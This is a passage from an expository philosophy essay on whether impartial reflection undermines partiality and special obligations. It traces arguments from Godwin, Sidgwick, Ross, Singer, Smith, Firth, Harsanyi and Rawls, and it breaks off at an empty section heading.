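# Does Impartial Reflection Undermine Partiality and Special Obligations?

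## What partiality, special obligations and impartial reflection are

Partiality means giving more weight to some people than to others because of one's relation to them. A woman acts with partiality if she can help either her brother or a stranger whose need is more urgent, but not both, and she helps her brother because he is her brother. Many people would say that she may do this, and some would say that she must. But many of the same people, when asked about morality in general terms, will agree that her brother matters no more than the stranger does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) locates the difficulty in the fact that people find abstract principles of impartiality plausible but give them much less room in their particular views and practices.

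Philosophers have argued about which side should give way since at least 1793, when William Godwin wrote that one ought to leave even one's own mother in a fire to save a more useful person. A recurring idea is that people would favour their own less, or not at all, if they knew more, reasoned better and thought for longer. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what one means by partiality, impartiality and reflection, since each word has several meanings.

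### Permissions and obligations to favour one's own

Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Permissions, which philosophers also call options or prerogatives, allow a person to bring about a result that is worse from an impartial standpoint because it is better for her or for someone close to her. If happiness came in units, she might be free to take one for herself, or give a friend two, when she could have given a stranger five. She would also do nothing wrong by giving the stranger the five.

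Some proposed permissions would instead let her give someone's interests less weight, including her own. Perhaps she may give up five units of her own so that a friend gets one. This is hard to explain if, as is usually thought, closeness makes favouritism acceptable, because nobody is closer to her than she is to herself. Perhaps she may also give a stranger one unit when she could have given three to someone who has been rude to her for no reason. But as Lange points out, that may only reflect what rude people deserve, which would be an impartial consideration rather than a case of partiality.

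A special obligation is a duty that a person has only to those with whom she has a particular relationship, and she wrongs them if she fails in it. General duties are owed to people simply as people, and consist of not mistreating them and giving them some limited help. Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, also counts promises, gratitude and amends for past wrongs as sources of special duties, and reserves the name "associative duties" for those that come from close relationships or group membership. The dispute about partiality is mostly about duties of relationship and membership, which can be called either "special obligations" or "associative duties".

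There is no agreed list of the relationships that give rise to special obligations. Scheffler mentions families, friends, neighbours, colleagues and compatriots, as well as teams, gangs and clubs, and finds no obvious feature that they all share. People choose some of these ties and are born into others, and in the larger groups most members never meet. Scheffler's explanation is that people can see almost any tie that matters to them as a source of duties. This would also explain why people who are sure of their duties to their own friends so readily dismiss the duties that others claim to have to a nation or a faith. Anyone who defends special obligations by appealing to how strongly people feel their family duties therefore has to explain why a gang member's sense of duty doesn't count, or accept that it does.

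Special obligations are also stronger than general duties in three ways. First, they can demand greater sacrifice. A person might have to risk her life to save her own child from drowning, but not to save a stranger. Second, they can take priority when duties conflict. If her brother and a stranger both need help and she can help only one, she may have to help her brother, sometimes even when his need is less urgent, although she would have had to help the stranger had the stranger been alone. Third, they can override other duties more easily. She might be allowed to harm a third person or violate someone's property rights to get her brother something he badly needs, where doing the same for a stranger would be wrong.

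Scheffler calls the claim about thresholds more controversial than the other two, and adds that the threshold can also move up. It may be permissible to inflict a small harm on one stranger to spare another a much greater one, but wrong to inflict that small harm on one's own brother for the same purpose. So special obligations can strengthen the duty not to harm, as well as create duties to provide extra benefits.

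They still have limits. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker gives the extreme case of choosing between one more minute of happy life for one's mother and another decade of it for a stranger. Choosing the minute would be wrong. One should favour one's mother if the stranger would gain only somewhat more, and there is a wide grey area between these cases. Hooker also agrees with the philosopher John Cottingham that the duty covers only what belongs to the agent, such as her time, energy and money. It does not cover a judge's deciding a case in a cousin's favour, because the judge would be giving away something held in trust.

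### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

An agent-neutral reason is a reason that holds for everyone alike, such as a reason to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. An agent-relative reason is one whose statement refers back to the person who has it, such as a reason to help *my* child. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970 under other names, and Derek Parfit supplied the present terms in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains Nagel's version with a phone call. Someone has a reason to ring a friend, because the call would make the friend happy. Either of two principles could lie behind that reason:

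- For every person *p* and every act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has a reason to promote *A*.
- For every person *p* and every act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has a reason to promote *A*.

If the principle mentions only "someone", the friendship is incidental, and the caller would have just as much reason to ring a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. The principle about *p*'s friend gives an agent-relative reason because its condition refers back to *p*.

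Both kinds of reason can support the same act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, Peter and Paul can each buy Mary a dinner she would enjoy. Her enjoyment gives both men the same agent-neutral reason to buy it. If Peter is her friend and Paul is not, Peter has a further reason that Paul would lack no matter how rich he was.

Much of the dispute is over whether such further reasons exist, because agent-neutral reasons can support similar duties. Suppose that everyone should look after her own friends because she knows their needs best and the world goes better when people do this. Her duty to look after her friends then derives from the general good. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a test. Suppose an agent can provide either *x* units of good for a friend or *x* + 1 units for a stranger, and choosing the stranger would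 do no further damage to her character, to the friendship or to friendship as an institution. If her reason to favour the friend came entirely from the general good, she must now choose the stranger. If the friendship counts in its own right, she still has a reason to favour the friend, which the extra unit need not outweigh.

### Impartial in what respect, and toward whom

Bernard Gert defines a person as impartial in a given respect and toward a given group exactly when her actions in that respect do not depend at all on which members of the group gain or lose by them. People often describe a person as simply impartial or not, but on Gert's definition that description is incomplete unless it specifies both the respect and the group.

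The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among her children in the care she gives them, and impartial among the candidates for the job. She ranks the candidates on merit, but merit has nothing to do with how she looks after her children. She is also partial, without inconsistency, because she gives her own children far more care than she gives anyone else's. The claim that reflection makes people "more impartial" therefore conveys very little unless one specifies in what respect and toward whom. Impartiality in Gert's sense is also not always good. A father who promises an heirloom to one of his two sons and then tosses a coin for it is impartial between them, but he wrongs the son he promised it to.

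Hooker thinks that Gert's account goes wrong when one extends it to applying rules. Some rules specify who should benefit, such as a rule that one should help friends and family first when the benefits are about the same size. A person can apply that rule impartially by attending only to the distinctions it draws, even though she favours her friends in doing so.

First-order impartiality is impartiality in daily choices, with no favour to anyone because of a relationship. Second-order impartiality is impartiality in choosing the rules, which may themselves permit or require favouring one's own. According to Hooker, a person living with complete first-order impartiality would keep giving away money, time and effort for as long as others gained at least a little more than the giver lost, and would give up both kidneys and heart if they could save three people. Second-order impartiality does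 not require such sacrifices. Someone might look for the rules that would be best for everyone, or that everyone could accept, and find among them a rule that parents should put their own children first. Applying a rule fairly also does not show that it was chosen impartially. Hooker imagines a man who campaigns for a moral code because it will benefit his own group, and then applies it to everybody with perfect fairness.

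An impartialist holds that any justified partiality must rest on an impartial principle, while a partialist holds that some justified partiality does not. Few people hold the extreme versions of these views. Godwin was what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a strict impartialist, someone who demands first-order impartiality at all times, but many impartialists accept partial conduct if it has an impartial justification. Most partialists give impartiality some role in morality. A moderate impartialist and a moderate partialist could treat their families in exactly the same way and disagree only about why they should.

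Lange sorts the positions by what they allow people to do, and leaves the question of justification for later. There are four:

- **No partiality.** There is no sound defence of favouring one's own, and the woman must help the stranger if that does more good. Shelly Kagan's work contains the most forceful case for this view.
- **Permissible partiality only.** She may help her brother, but she never has to, and would do no wrong if she always chose what was impartially best.
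- **Required partiality only.** She has special obligations and no mere permissions. This seems plausible for parents and much less so for the way people treat themselves, since most think that they may put themselves first and not that they must.
- **Full partiality.** She has permissions in some cases and obligations in others. Lange takes this to be what most people believe.

Reflection could move a person from one of these positions to another without taking her all the way to the first. Someone who moves from full partiality to merely permissible partiality gives up her special obligations but keeps her freedom to favour her brother.

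### Reflective equilibrium and idealized reflection

The standard account of moral reflection is John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. It starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Read strictly, the last condition excludes a mother's judgement about her own child when the child's interests are at stake, but not the judgement that parents in general should put their children first, which someone with no children can also make.

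One then looks for principles that fit and explain the judgements, and revises one or the other where they conflict. Suppose the woman thinks that she ought to help her brother, but accepts that equal suffering has an equal claim on anyone who can relieve it. She could give up the judgement about her brother, restrict the principle to, say, public officials, or look for a rule that lets everyone put siblings first and that everyone could accept. The method does not favour any of these in advance.

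In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person only makes their initial judgements more consistent. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and they may give up any initial judgement. They may also use a device such as an imaginary unbiased judge or a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing who they will be, but only if they find the device convincing on reflection.

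Taken to its limit, the method would require a person to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, and Rawls doubted that anyone could do that. Philosophers who want to know where it would lead therefore have to talk about idealized reflection, which is reflection with more information, better reasoning and more time than people have. A psychologist can find out what people conclude after an hour's thought, but what they would conclude after idealized reflection is a conjecture. Idealized reflection might not even lead to a single conclusion. Rawls allowed that one person could arrive at different equilibria depending on the course of the reflection, and two people who start from different judgements may well reach different conclusions.

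Ordinary reflection may be a poor guide to ideal reflection. In a 2015 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and framing of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

### Three questions about reflection

Whether reflection makes people more impartial is a question for psychology. Researchers can test this by asking people for a judgement, having them reflect in a specified way, and seeing whether their answer changes. The result will hold for that way of reflecting, and for impartiality in the respect and toward the group tested.

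No such experiment can settle alone whether reflection gives people good reason to be more impartial. A shift towards impartiality could result from the order of the questions. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that even a well-informed person can search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the principles that result. Conversely, there might be excellent reasons to favour one's family less, even if they don't change most people's minds.

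Some methods of reflection may also guarantee their result in advance. In 1952 Roderick Firth defined moral judgements by the reactions of an ideal observer, and he stipulated that this observer has no particular interests. Such an observer cannot side with her brother out of loyalty, so her verdict is not independent evidence against loyalty. The argument then has to be about whether a judge without attachments is the right one to consult. Theorists who derive morality from an imaginary agreement do something similar when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, they restrict the bargaining "so as to guarantee" second-order impartiality, although the resulting rules may still leave plenty of room for first-order partiality. Other methods can favour partiality in advance. Narrow reflective equilibrium allows only small corrections to a person's initial judgements, so someone who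 starts out convinced that her brother comes first will almost certainly still believe it at the end, and Godwin could fairly reply that she had never tested the belief.

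## The case for impartial concern from Godwin to Singer, 1793 to 1972

### Godwin's fire

In his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), Godwin imagined a fire that has trapped François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, and his chambermaid. A rescuer has time to save only one of them. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a novel with a thinly veiled attack on the French monarchy. Godwin thought the rescuer should save him because the book would cure thousands of readers of some error or vice, and they would go on to improve others. He concluded that the rescuer should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother. "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'," he asked (as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), that could change which life was worth more?

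Godwin sets out his premises in *Of Justice*, the chapter that contains the case. (In later editions the chambermaid is a valet, and the relatives are a brother and a father.) He takes justice to cover all of moral duty, and defines it as impartial treatment that depends only on the recipient's qualities and the giver's means. He adds that everyone must do all the good they can. He also holds that people differ in worth, and that Fénelon is worth more than the chambermaid because his higher faculties make him capable of "a more refined and genuine happiness" and because he will do more for other people. Finally, being the rescuer's mother must not be one of the qualities that count.

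The argument does not need the ranking of faculties. Someone who thinks that all lives are equally valuable might still save a surgeon first, for the sake of the surgeon's future patients. But the argument does need the assumption that benefits to different people add up. Someone can be impartial without accepting that, so impartiality alone does not require saving Fénelon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher John Taurek's 1977 argument about a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others. Taurek thought that heading straight for the five would leave the one with no chance, and that the lifeguard would show everyone equal respect by tossing a coin.

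Most people would resist the premise about the mother, because "my" marks a relationship with a woman who may have fed and raised the rescuer for years. Godwin replied that a benefactor deserves esteem for having helped a human being, and that it makes no difference which one. If two people each prefer their own benefactor, he argued, they cannot both be right, because the same man cannot be both better and worse than his neighbour. This argument assumes that preferring someone means judging him to be better. But a daughter can save her mother without thinking her the better person, and if there are agent-relative reasons, two daughters could each be right to save her own mother.

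Godwin also made a claim about reflection, writing that anyone who rejected his principles must think that people would stop being good or happy once they saw things as they are. He thought the best test of virtue was to imagine an impartial spectator, such as an angel looking down without human prejudices, and to act on that spectator's estimate of one's neighbours. If a woman favours a friend because she knows less about the merits of strangers, she is still mistaken, though her ignorance excuses her. This is a good argument against favouritism that rests on an inflated opinion of one's friends. But it doesn't show that a daughter is mistaken if she knows exactly what her mother is like and saves her anyway, unless one assumes that an accurate observer would give the relationship no weight.

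Godwin extended his demands from fires to property. According to *Of Justice*, people hold their property in trust for mankind and may not spend a shilling of it on a whim. A neighbour who needs ten pounds that someone else can spare has a right to the money, unless it could do more good elsewhere. Godwin allowed that people should ordinarily provide for their spouses, children and relations before strangers, but only because society had no better way of matching those who need care with those who can give it. He expected more urgent claims to override this priority constantly.

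### Godwin's later concessions

By the end of the 1790s Godwin had changed his mind about family affection, though not about justice. In *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), he answered Samuel Parr, a clergyman who had preached against "universal philanthropy" the year before. He repeated an admission from the preface to his novel *St. Leon* (1799), that private affections are inseparable from human nature and compatible with an active sense of justice. He also quoted his memoir of his late wife, Mary Wollstonecraft, where he had written that a man who lives among his family has many chances to give small pleasures and may become readier to help strangers.

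The concession depends on a distinction between the motive for an act and the criterion that makes it virtuous. In 1793 Godwin had thought people should usually treat their families as common morality requires, but from different motives. He now thought the motives should usually be the same too. A father should look after his child out of love, and need not have the general good in mind. But his care is virtuous only so far as it serves the general good, and he should remind himself of that criterion as often as pious people say their prayers.

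Godwin also returned to the fire case, writing that few people would blame a man who rescued his father without hesitation, because the same feeling leads to a thousand good acts. He considered the habit of loving one's father so useful that one has to weigh the good of saving Fénelon against the harm of violating the habit. He did not say whether the good would outweigh the harm. But he thought saving Fénelon need not be coldly calculated, since a person could do it out of passion for the welfare of millions. He regretted using an author as his example, because the benefits of books are too remote to stir the imagination. He also thought that Lucius Junius Brutus "probably did well" to put his own sons to death for the sake of the Roman republic.

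Sydney Smith, in his *Review of Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1802–03), approved of Godwin's recantation of the principle that general utility should be the immediate motive of action. Godwin had changed his view only about motives. He justified every concession to family feeling impartially, on the ground that affection makes people happier and more useful. A partialist would still object that this makes a father's claim on his son depend on how much good it does to love one's father. Bernard Williams later objected to asking for such a justification at all.

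### Sidgwick's principles and the conflict with self-interest

Godwin mostly took it for granted that truth was on the side of impartiality. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick tried to find out whether it was. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, which first appeared in 1874, looked for moral principles that would be self-evident without merely repeating common opinion or going round in a circle. He set four conditions for them. The terms had to be clear, the principle had to remain self-evident on careful reflection, it had to be consistent with other such principles, and people had to agree on it generally. His argument bears on partiality as follows:

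1. From the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's.
2. A rational being must aim at good generally, as far as her efforts can achieve it, and not merely at some part of it.
3. Her own good and the good of her family and friends are only parts of the general good.
4. So she needs an impartial justification for putting them first, such as that she knows their needs better or can do more for them than for strangers.

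Sidgwick regarded the first two steps as self-evident, and the other two apply them to favouring one's own. The conclusion still allows much of ordinary family life, because a mother usually knows her own child's needs best, but it gives no weight to the relationship itself.

Sidgwick did not think that this settled what a rational person should do. He admitted that he found it hard to deny the "authority" of self-love, or that it is rational to seek one's own happiness. He argued that rational egoism contains a self-evident principle of prudence, just as utilitarianism has a rational basis in the principle of benevolence. The principle of prudence is that people should care equally about all the times of their own lives. This principle is compatible with caring equally about everyone else. The conflict comes from the egoist's further claim that each person's ultimate aim should be her own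 happiness, which Sidgwick could not refute. In the book's concluding chapter, he wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental, and that he did not see how to prove that it is not also fundamental to what each of them should ultimately pursue.

Suppose that a woman can save several strangers only by dying. On Sidgwick's view, it would be rational for her to sacrifice herself out of benevolence, and also rational to refuse out of self-interest. A God who rewarded such sacrifices would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick did not think ethics could prove that such a God exists. The first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* ends with the word "failure". The unresolved conflict was also awkward by his own standards, because he had written that when two intuitions conflict, at least one of them must contain an error, and he never established which one did.

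Sidgwick called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. Neither self-interest nor benevolence gives the woman a reason to help her brother simply because he is her brother. Self-interest gives her a reason to help him if his happiness adds to hers, and benevolence gives her a reason to help him as one person among many. Earlier in the book, Sidgwick had examined the common-sense duties to relatives and friends and found them too vague to be self-evident.

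### Equal importance and one's own life

Thomas Nagel accepts Sidgwick's first principle and doubts the second. In a 2023 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that nobody's good counts for more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, and that people can take up this point of view in imagination. He then asks whether this point of view should dominate practical reasoning, or whether it is also fundamental that each person has her own life to live. A woman might agree that her plans matter no more than anyone else's and still have a special reason to carry them out because they are hers.

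The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Reflections of a Moral Realist* describes Nagel's first book, *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), as an attempt to prove on logical grounds that people should care about everyone else's life as much as their own. According to that book, anyone who does not fails to recognise herself "as merely one person among others". By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel thought that the detached and personal standpoints could not always be reconciled. His change of view is a counterexample to the idea that careful thought always moves people in Godwin's direction, though one philosopher's career proves little about reflection in general.

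Nagel's reply shows that Sidgwick's second principle does not follow from his first. Sidgwick could say that he never claimed it did, since he thought the second principle was self-evident. But then it has to meet his condition of general agreement, and it is hard to see how it can if people who have thought about it as carefully as Nagel are unconvinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Sidgwick may have meant only that people are *morally* bound to aim at the general good. If so, the woman could accept both principles and still have a non-moral reason to put her own life first.

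A defender of special obligations would want more than this. The fact that a woman has her own life to live might explain why she may help her brother before a stranger, but not why she would wrong him by refusing.

### Ross and Broad on special ties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross objected to the form of utilitarianism that G. E. Moore had defended, on which the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Ross argued that this theory treats other people as if all that mattered morally about them were that one might benefit them. They may also be one's spouse, child, parent, friend or compatriot, or someone to whom one has made a promise, and he thought each of these relations was the basis of a duty.

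Ross called such duties *prima facie* duties, meaning that each makes an act obligatory unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. His list includes doing good to people in general, so the readers of *Telemachus* count for something, but so does the rescuer's mother. It also includes gratitude, although Godwin had said that a preference for one's own benefactor was no part of justice or virtue. To show that these duties are more than ways of producing good, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. He thought it obvious that one should keep the promise. He offered no formula for harder cases, where people must judge for themselves which duty is weightier.

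Ross also believed these duties were self-evident to any sufficiently mature person who gave them enough attention. His method was therefore close to Sidgwick's, but it led him to accept duties that Sidgwick had rejected as too vague. Their disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes careful reflection will settle the matter, since each could cite the other as someone who had reflected carefully and reached the wrong answer.

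In the middle of the twentieth century, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called the common-sense view "self-referential altruism". On this view, people should care about others for their own sake, but the view is self-referential because the strength of each claim depends on how the other person is related to the agent, as *her* child, say, or *her* compatriot. Sidgwick's two ultimate aims, one's own happiness and everyone's, did not include this kind of concern.

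Broad's description also suggests a reply to Godwin. The word "my" needs no magic if the principle is that everyone should look after their own parents, because that principle applies to everyone alike and ranks nobody's mother above anyone else's. An impartialist can still ask why being someone's child should matter in itself when being a member of her gang should not. Ross thought the duties he described needed no further explanation, and Broad's label does not provide one.

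### Singer's drowning child

The most influential modern argument for helping strangers makes no appeal to the point of view of the universe, and does not rank people by their worth. Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing about the refugees from East Bengal, of whom there were at least nine million. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors of all kinds had given about £65 million. Singer assumed that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and added a principle that he stated in two versions:

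- **Strong:** people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
- **Weak:** people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

Both versions of Singer's principle imply that a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though he will get his clothes muddy. Neither makes the duty depend on how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. Singer argued that relief organisations could now direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on her own street. Even if £5 from everyone in the donor's position would be enough, not everyone will give it, so she can prevent more suffering by giving more. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is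 wrong to spend the money instead on new clothes bought only to look well dressed.

Godwin told Parr that a case like the fire would scarcely happen once in an age, but Singer's argument makes such choices constant. If a donation can save a life, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people in rich countries are always choosing who lives and who dies, whether they acknowledge it or not. Godwin had already moved toward this view in his remarks about the shilling and the ten pounds. Singer reached it from a weaker premise, which requires people only to prevent what is bad, not to produce as much good as possible.

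One objection is that hardly anyone judges like this. Singer replied that how people judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is valid. He granted that societies need rules against killing and stealing more than they need rules about helping outsiders, but thought that this explained the usual line between duty and charity without justifying it. He later made a similar argument about evolution. Singer sets people's judgements aside a little too quickly, because much of his principle's appeal comes from what they already think about the pond. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium could keep that judgement and adopt a narrower principle, such as a duty to carry out occasional rescues that require little sacrifice. Singer's arguments about distance and numbers are reasons against the narrower principle, but they have to be weighed against the judgements that support it.

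Singer's examples show little about what we owe our families, because the child in the pond and the refugee in Bengal are both strangers. One can agree that distance is irrelevant and still think that kinship matters, since a brother who lives in Bengal is still a brother. Singer's strong principle also leaves room for special obligations, because he counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a sacrifice of comparable moral importance. If neglecting one's own child is wrong in itself, the principle does not require a parent to do so to save a stranger's child.

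Singer himself thought that the strong version was correct. It would require people to give until giving more would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it would prevent in Bengal. A parent who followed it would give her own children's suffering the same weight as that of other children. The weak version would let her stop sooner, when giving more would mean sacrificing something morally significant. She could reasonably say that her children's schooling was significant, but it would be much harder to say that about a second bicycle.

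## Ideal observers and the veil of ignorance, 1952 to 1982

Sidgwick wrote of the point of view of the universe, but added "if I may say so" because the universe doesn't literally have one. Between 1952 and 1982, several philosophers and an economist tried to replace his metaphor with something more exact. Some described an imaginary judge, and others an imaginary choice made by people who don't know who they are. Whether either device provides evidence against partiality depends on how much impartiality its designer built in.

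### Smith's impartial spectator

The idea of an imaginary impartial judge is older than Godwin's fire example. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), wrote that people can compare their own interests with someone else's only "from the place and with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either of them. He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man would express his sorrow and then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting a hundred million people die to save the finger. Smith thought benevolence was too weak to explain this horror. He attributed it to conscience, which he pictured as an impartial spectator who reminds each person that he is "but one of the multitude".

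This spectator corrects self-love, but he doesn't make Godwin's demands. Smith held that a poor man must not steal from a rich one even if he would gain much more than the rich man lost. Smith also left room for family feeling. As AdamSmithWorks' *Father's Day Advice from Adam Smith* points out, he rejected the Stoic Epictetus's advice to view the death of one's own child as a stranger would. So a judge can be free of attachments and still approve of them in other people.

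### Firth's ideal observer

Firth's 1952 definition of moral judgements by an ideal observer's reactions is the best-known modern form of the theory. Jason Kawall stresses that such an observer does not detect a rightness that was already there. The act is right *because* the observer would favour it. Firth gave the observer six traits:

- **Omniscient** about all facts other than moral ones.
- **Omnipercipient**, or able to imagine all those facts vividly.
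- **Disinterested**, or without any particular interests.
- **Dispassionate**, or without emotions.
- **Consistent** in judging similar cases.
- **Normal** in all other respects.

Most of the traits Firth gives his ideal observer are compatible with loyalty. A mother could know everything about her own daughter and a stranger's, imagine both their lives vividly, judge other parents by the standard she applies to herself, and still want her own daughter rescued first. But the observer must also be disinterested, which rules out that preference before the observer considers any case. Firth's observer therefore doesn't support Godwin's prediction that people would become impartial once they saw things as they are, because better information alone wouldn't turn the mother into the observer.

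A disinterested observer might still approve of mothers who save their own daughters, as Smith's spectator might. But it is hard to know what such an observer would approve of. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a purely disinterested being might not support any moral system at all. If she has no emotions and wants nothing for anyone, she seems to have no reason to care whether either child gets out of the water.

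We could make the ideal observer compassionate, but then we have to decide how she distributes her compassion. If she cares equally about everyone, she will judge much as Sidgwick's benevolent person would, but if she cares as ordinary people do, she will have favourites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about patriotism. An observer who is loyal to France is no guide for a German, and an observer free of such loyalties may be no guide for anyone who has them. A defender could say that she approves of French people's loyalty to France and Germans' loyalty to Germany. That seems the best reply, but it means she accepts an agent-relative principle, and none of her listed traits explains why she would.

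Critics have also charged ideal observer theories with circularity. If an ideal observer is someone who always judges correctly, and a correct judgement is one that an ideal observer would make, the theory is empty. Firth avoided the obvious version of this problem by making the observer omniscient only about non-moral facts. But he still needed a reason to make the observer disinterested. If the reason is that loyalty distorts moral judgement, he has assumed that loyalty is not morally relevant, which partialists deny.

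Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that Firth idealized the observer too much. Firth had written that any plausible description of her would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe prefers to build the judge up from ordinary experience, as Smith did. People want to deserve approval as well as receive it. They notice that the bystanders who judge them are often misinformed or have a stake in the matter, so they imagine a bystander with neither fault. This is a better reason for consulting a disinterested judge than Firth's definition provides, at least when two people are in dispute, but it doesn't follow that a mother should feel about her daughter as the judge does.

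### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a different kind of observer in 1953. Firth's observer has no stake in anyone's life, while Harsanyi's has an equal stake in everyone's, because she is about to become one of the people affected and doesn't know which. She therefore has every reason to care what happens, which disposes of Brandt's worry. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the principles behind his argument, which runs as follows:

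1. One arrangement is at least as good as another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like it at least as much.
2. Because she is rational, she values a gamble by its expected utility. She multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results.
3. Because she is sympathetic, when she imagines taking someone's place she also takes on that person's tastes, and so ranks outcomes as that person does.
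4. If there are *n* people, her chance of being each of them is 1/*n*. An arrangement that gives them utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ is therefore worth (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n* to her, which is their average utility.
5. So the best arrangement is the one with the highest average utility. If the number of people is fixed, it also has the highest total.

The utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose Ann's favourite fruit is a banana, with a utility of 1, and her least favourite is a coconut, with a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a banana and a 20 per cent chance of a coconut, the apple has a utility of 0.8. Suppose also that Ann gets 0.3 from a strawberry, while Bob gets 0.6 from a strawberry and 0.3 from an apple. Giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is then worth 0.7 to the observer, and the reverse is worth 0.3.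 This assumes that one can compare Ann's utilities with Bob's, which is controversial.

Amartya Sen objected that utility in this sense need not measure well-being. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's illustration, utility is the square root of well-being, so each extra unit of well-being adds less utility. Two people with five units of well-being each then have an average utility of about 2.2, while one person with ten and another with none have an average of about 1.6. The observer therefore prefers the equal split, although total well-being is the same. If Sen is right, Harsanyi's argument may support giving priority to the worse off rather than classical utilitarianism. Sen's objection makes little difference to partiality, since neither view gives extra weight to anyone for being the agent's own child.

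The equal weights come entirely from the equal chances. If Ann's mother assigned herself a three in four chance of being Ann and a one in four chance of being Bob, the same reasoning would make Ann's utility count three times as much as Bob's. Expected utility theory allows this, but Step 1 rules it out, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend that step as an expression of impartiality. Harsanyi discovered that an impartial person should add up utilities, which is far from obvious, but he did not show that Ann's mother should be impartial about Ann.

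The mother's love for Ann enters the calculation at step 3. An observer who imagines being the mother also imagines loving Ann, so the mother's grief if Ann died would lower the average. But that grief would count in the same way as an equally large disappointment over fruit. Harsanyi's observer treats attachments as affecting how well people's lives go, never as reasons in their own right.

### Rawls's original position

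John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about history and the world, but not who they are, what position they hold in their society, or what they think makes life worth living. So they don't know whom they love or whether they belong to a church. Rawls argued that they would choose the greatest possible liberty for everyone, and would permit inequalities only if they benefited the worst off.

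Rawls's parties do not assign probabilities to being one person or another. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, took them instead to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He argued that this rule leads to absurd decisions and that they should maximize expected utility. According to Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, the disagreement is a conflict between moral ideals rather than a technical dispute about rational choice, with Rawls modelling autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, and Harsanyi modelling impersonality. If so, each man's conclusions largely reflect the ideals he built into the device. This would not have troubled Rawls, since reflective equilibrium leaves people free to reject the device.

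Rawls also applied his device more narrowly than Firth or Harsanyi applied theirs. The parties in the original position choose only the most general principles of social justice. Someone who accepts those principles must support fair institutions and pay her taxes, but she can spend her evenings and the rest of her money on her own children. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that Rawls assumed that society consists of families and paid little attention to injustice inside them. His theory therefore largely leaves out partiality within the home, and the original position cannot count as an argument against such partiality.

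In 1973 Thomas Nagel objected that what people think makes life worth living is morally relevant information, and that some of them lose more than others when the veil hides it. He thought the original position presupposes that the best one can wish for people is "the unimpeded pursuit" of their own paths. Michael Sandel argued in 1982 that the original position favours individual fulfilment over solidarity. A woman might believe that the best life is shared with fellow believers under laws that reflect their faith. Behind the veil she can't argue for those laws, but a man who only wants to be left alone will probably get what he wants.

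Rawls can reply that a religious believer might turn out to belong to a minority faith, and would then be glad of religious liberty. This seems a good reply about what laws a state may impose on people who disagree. It is less persuasive as a reason for her to think of her faith as something she might just as well not have had.

### Three children in the water

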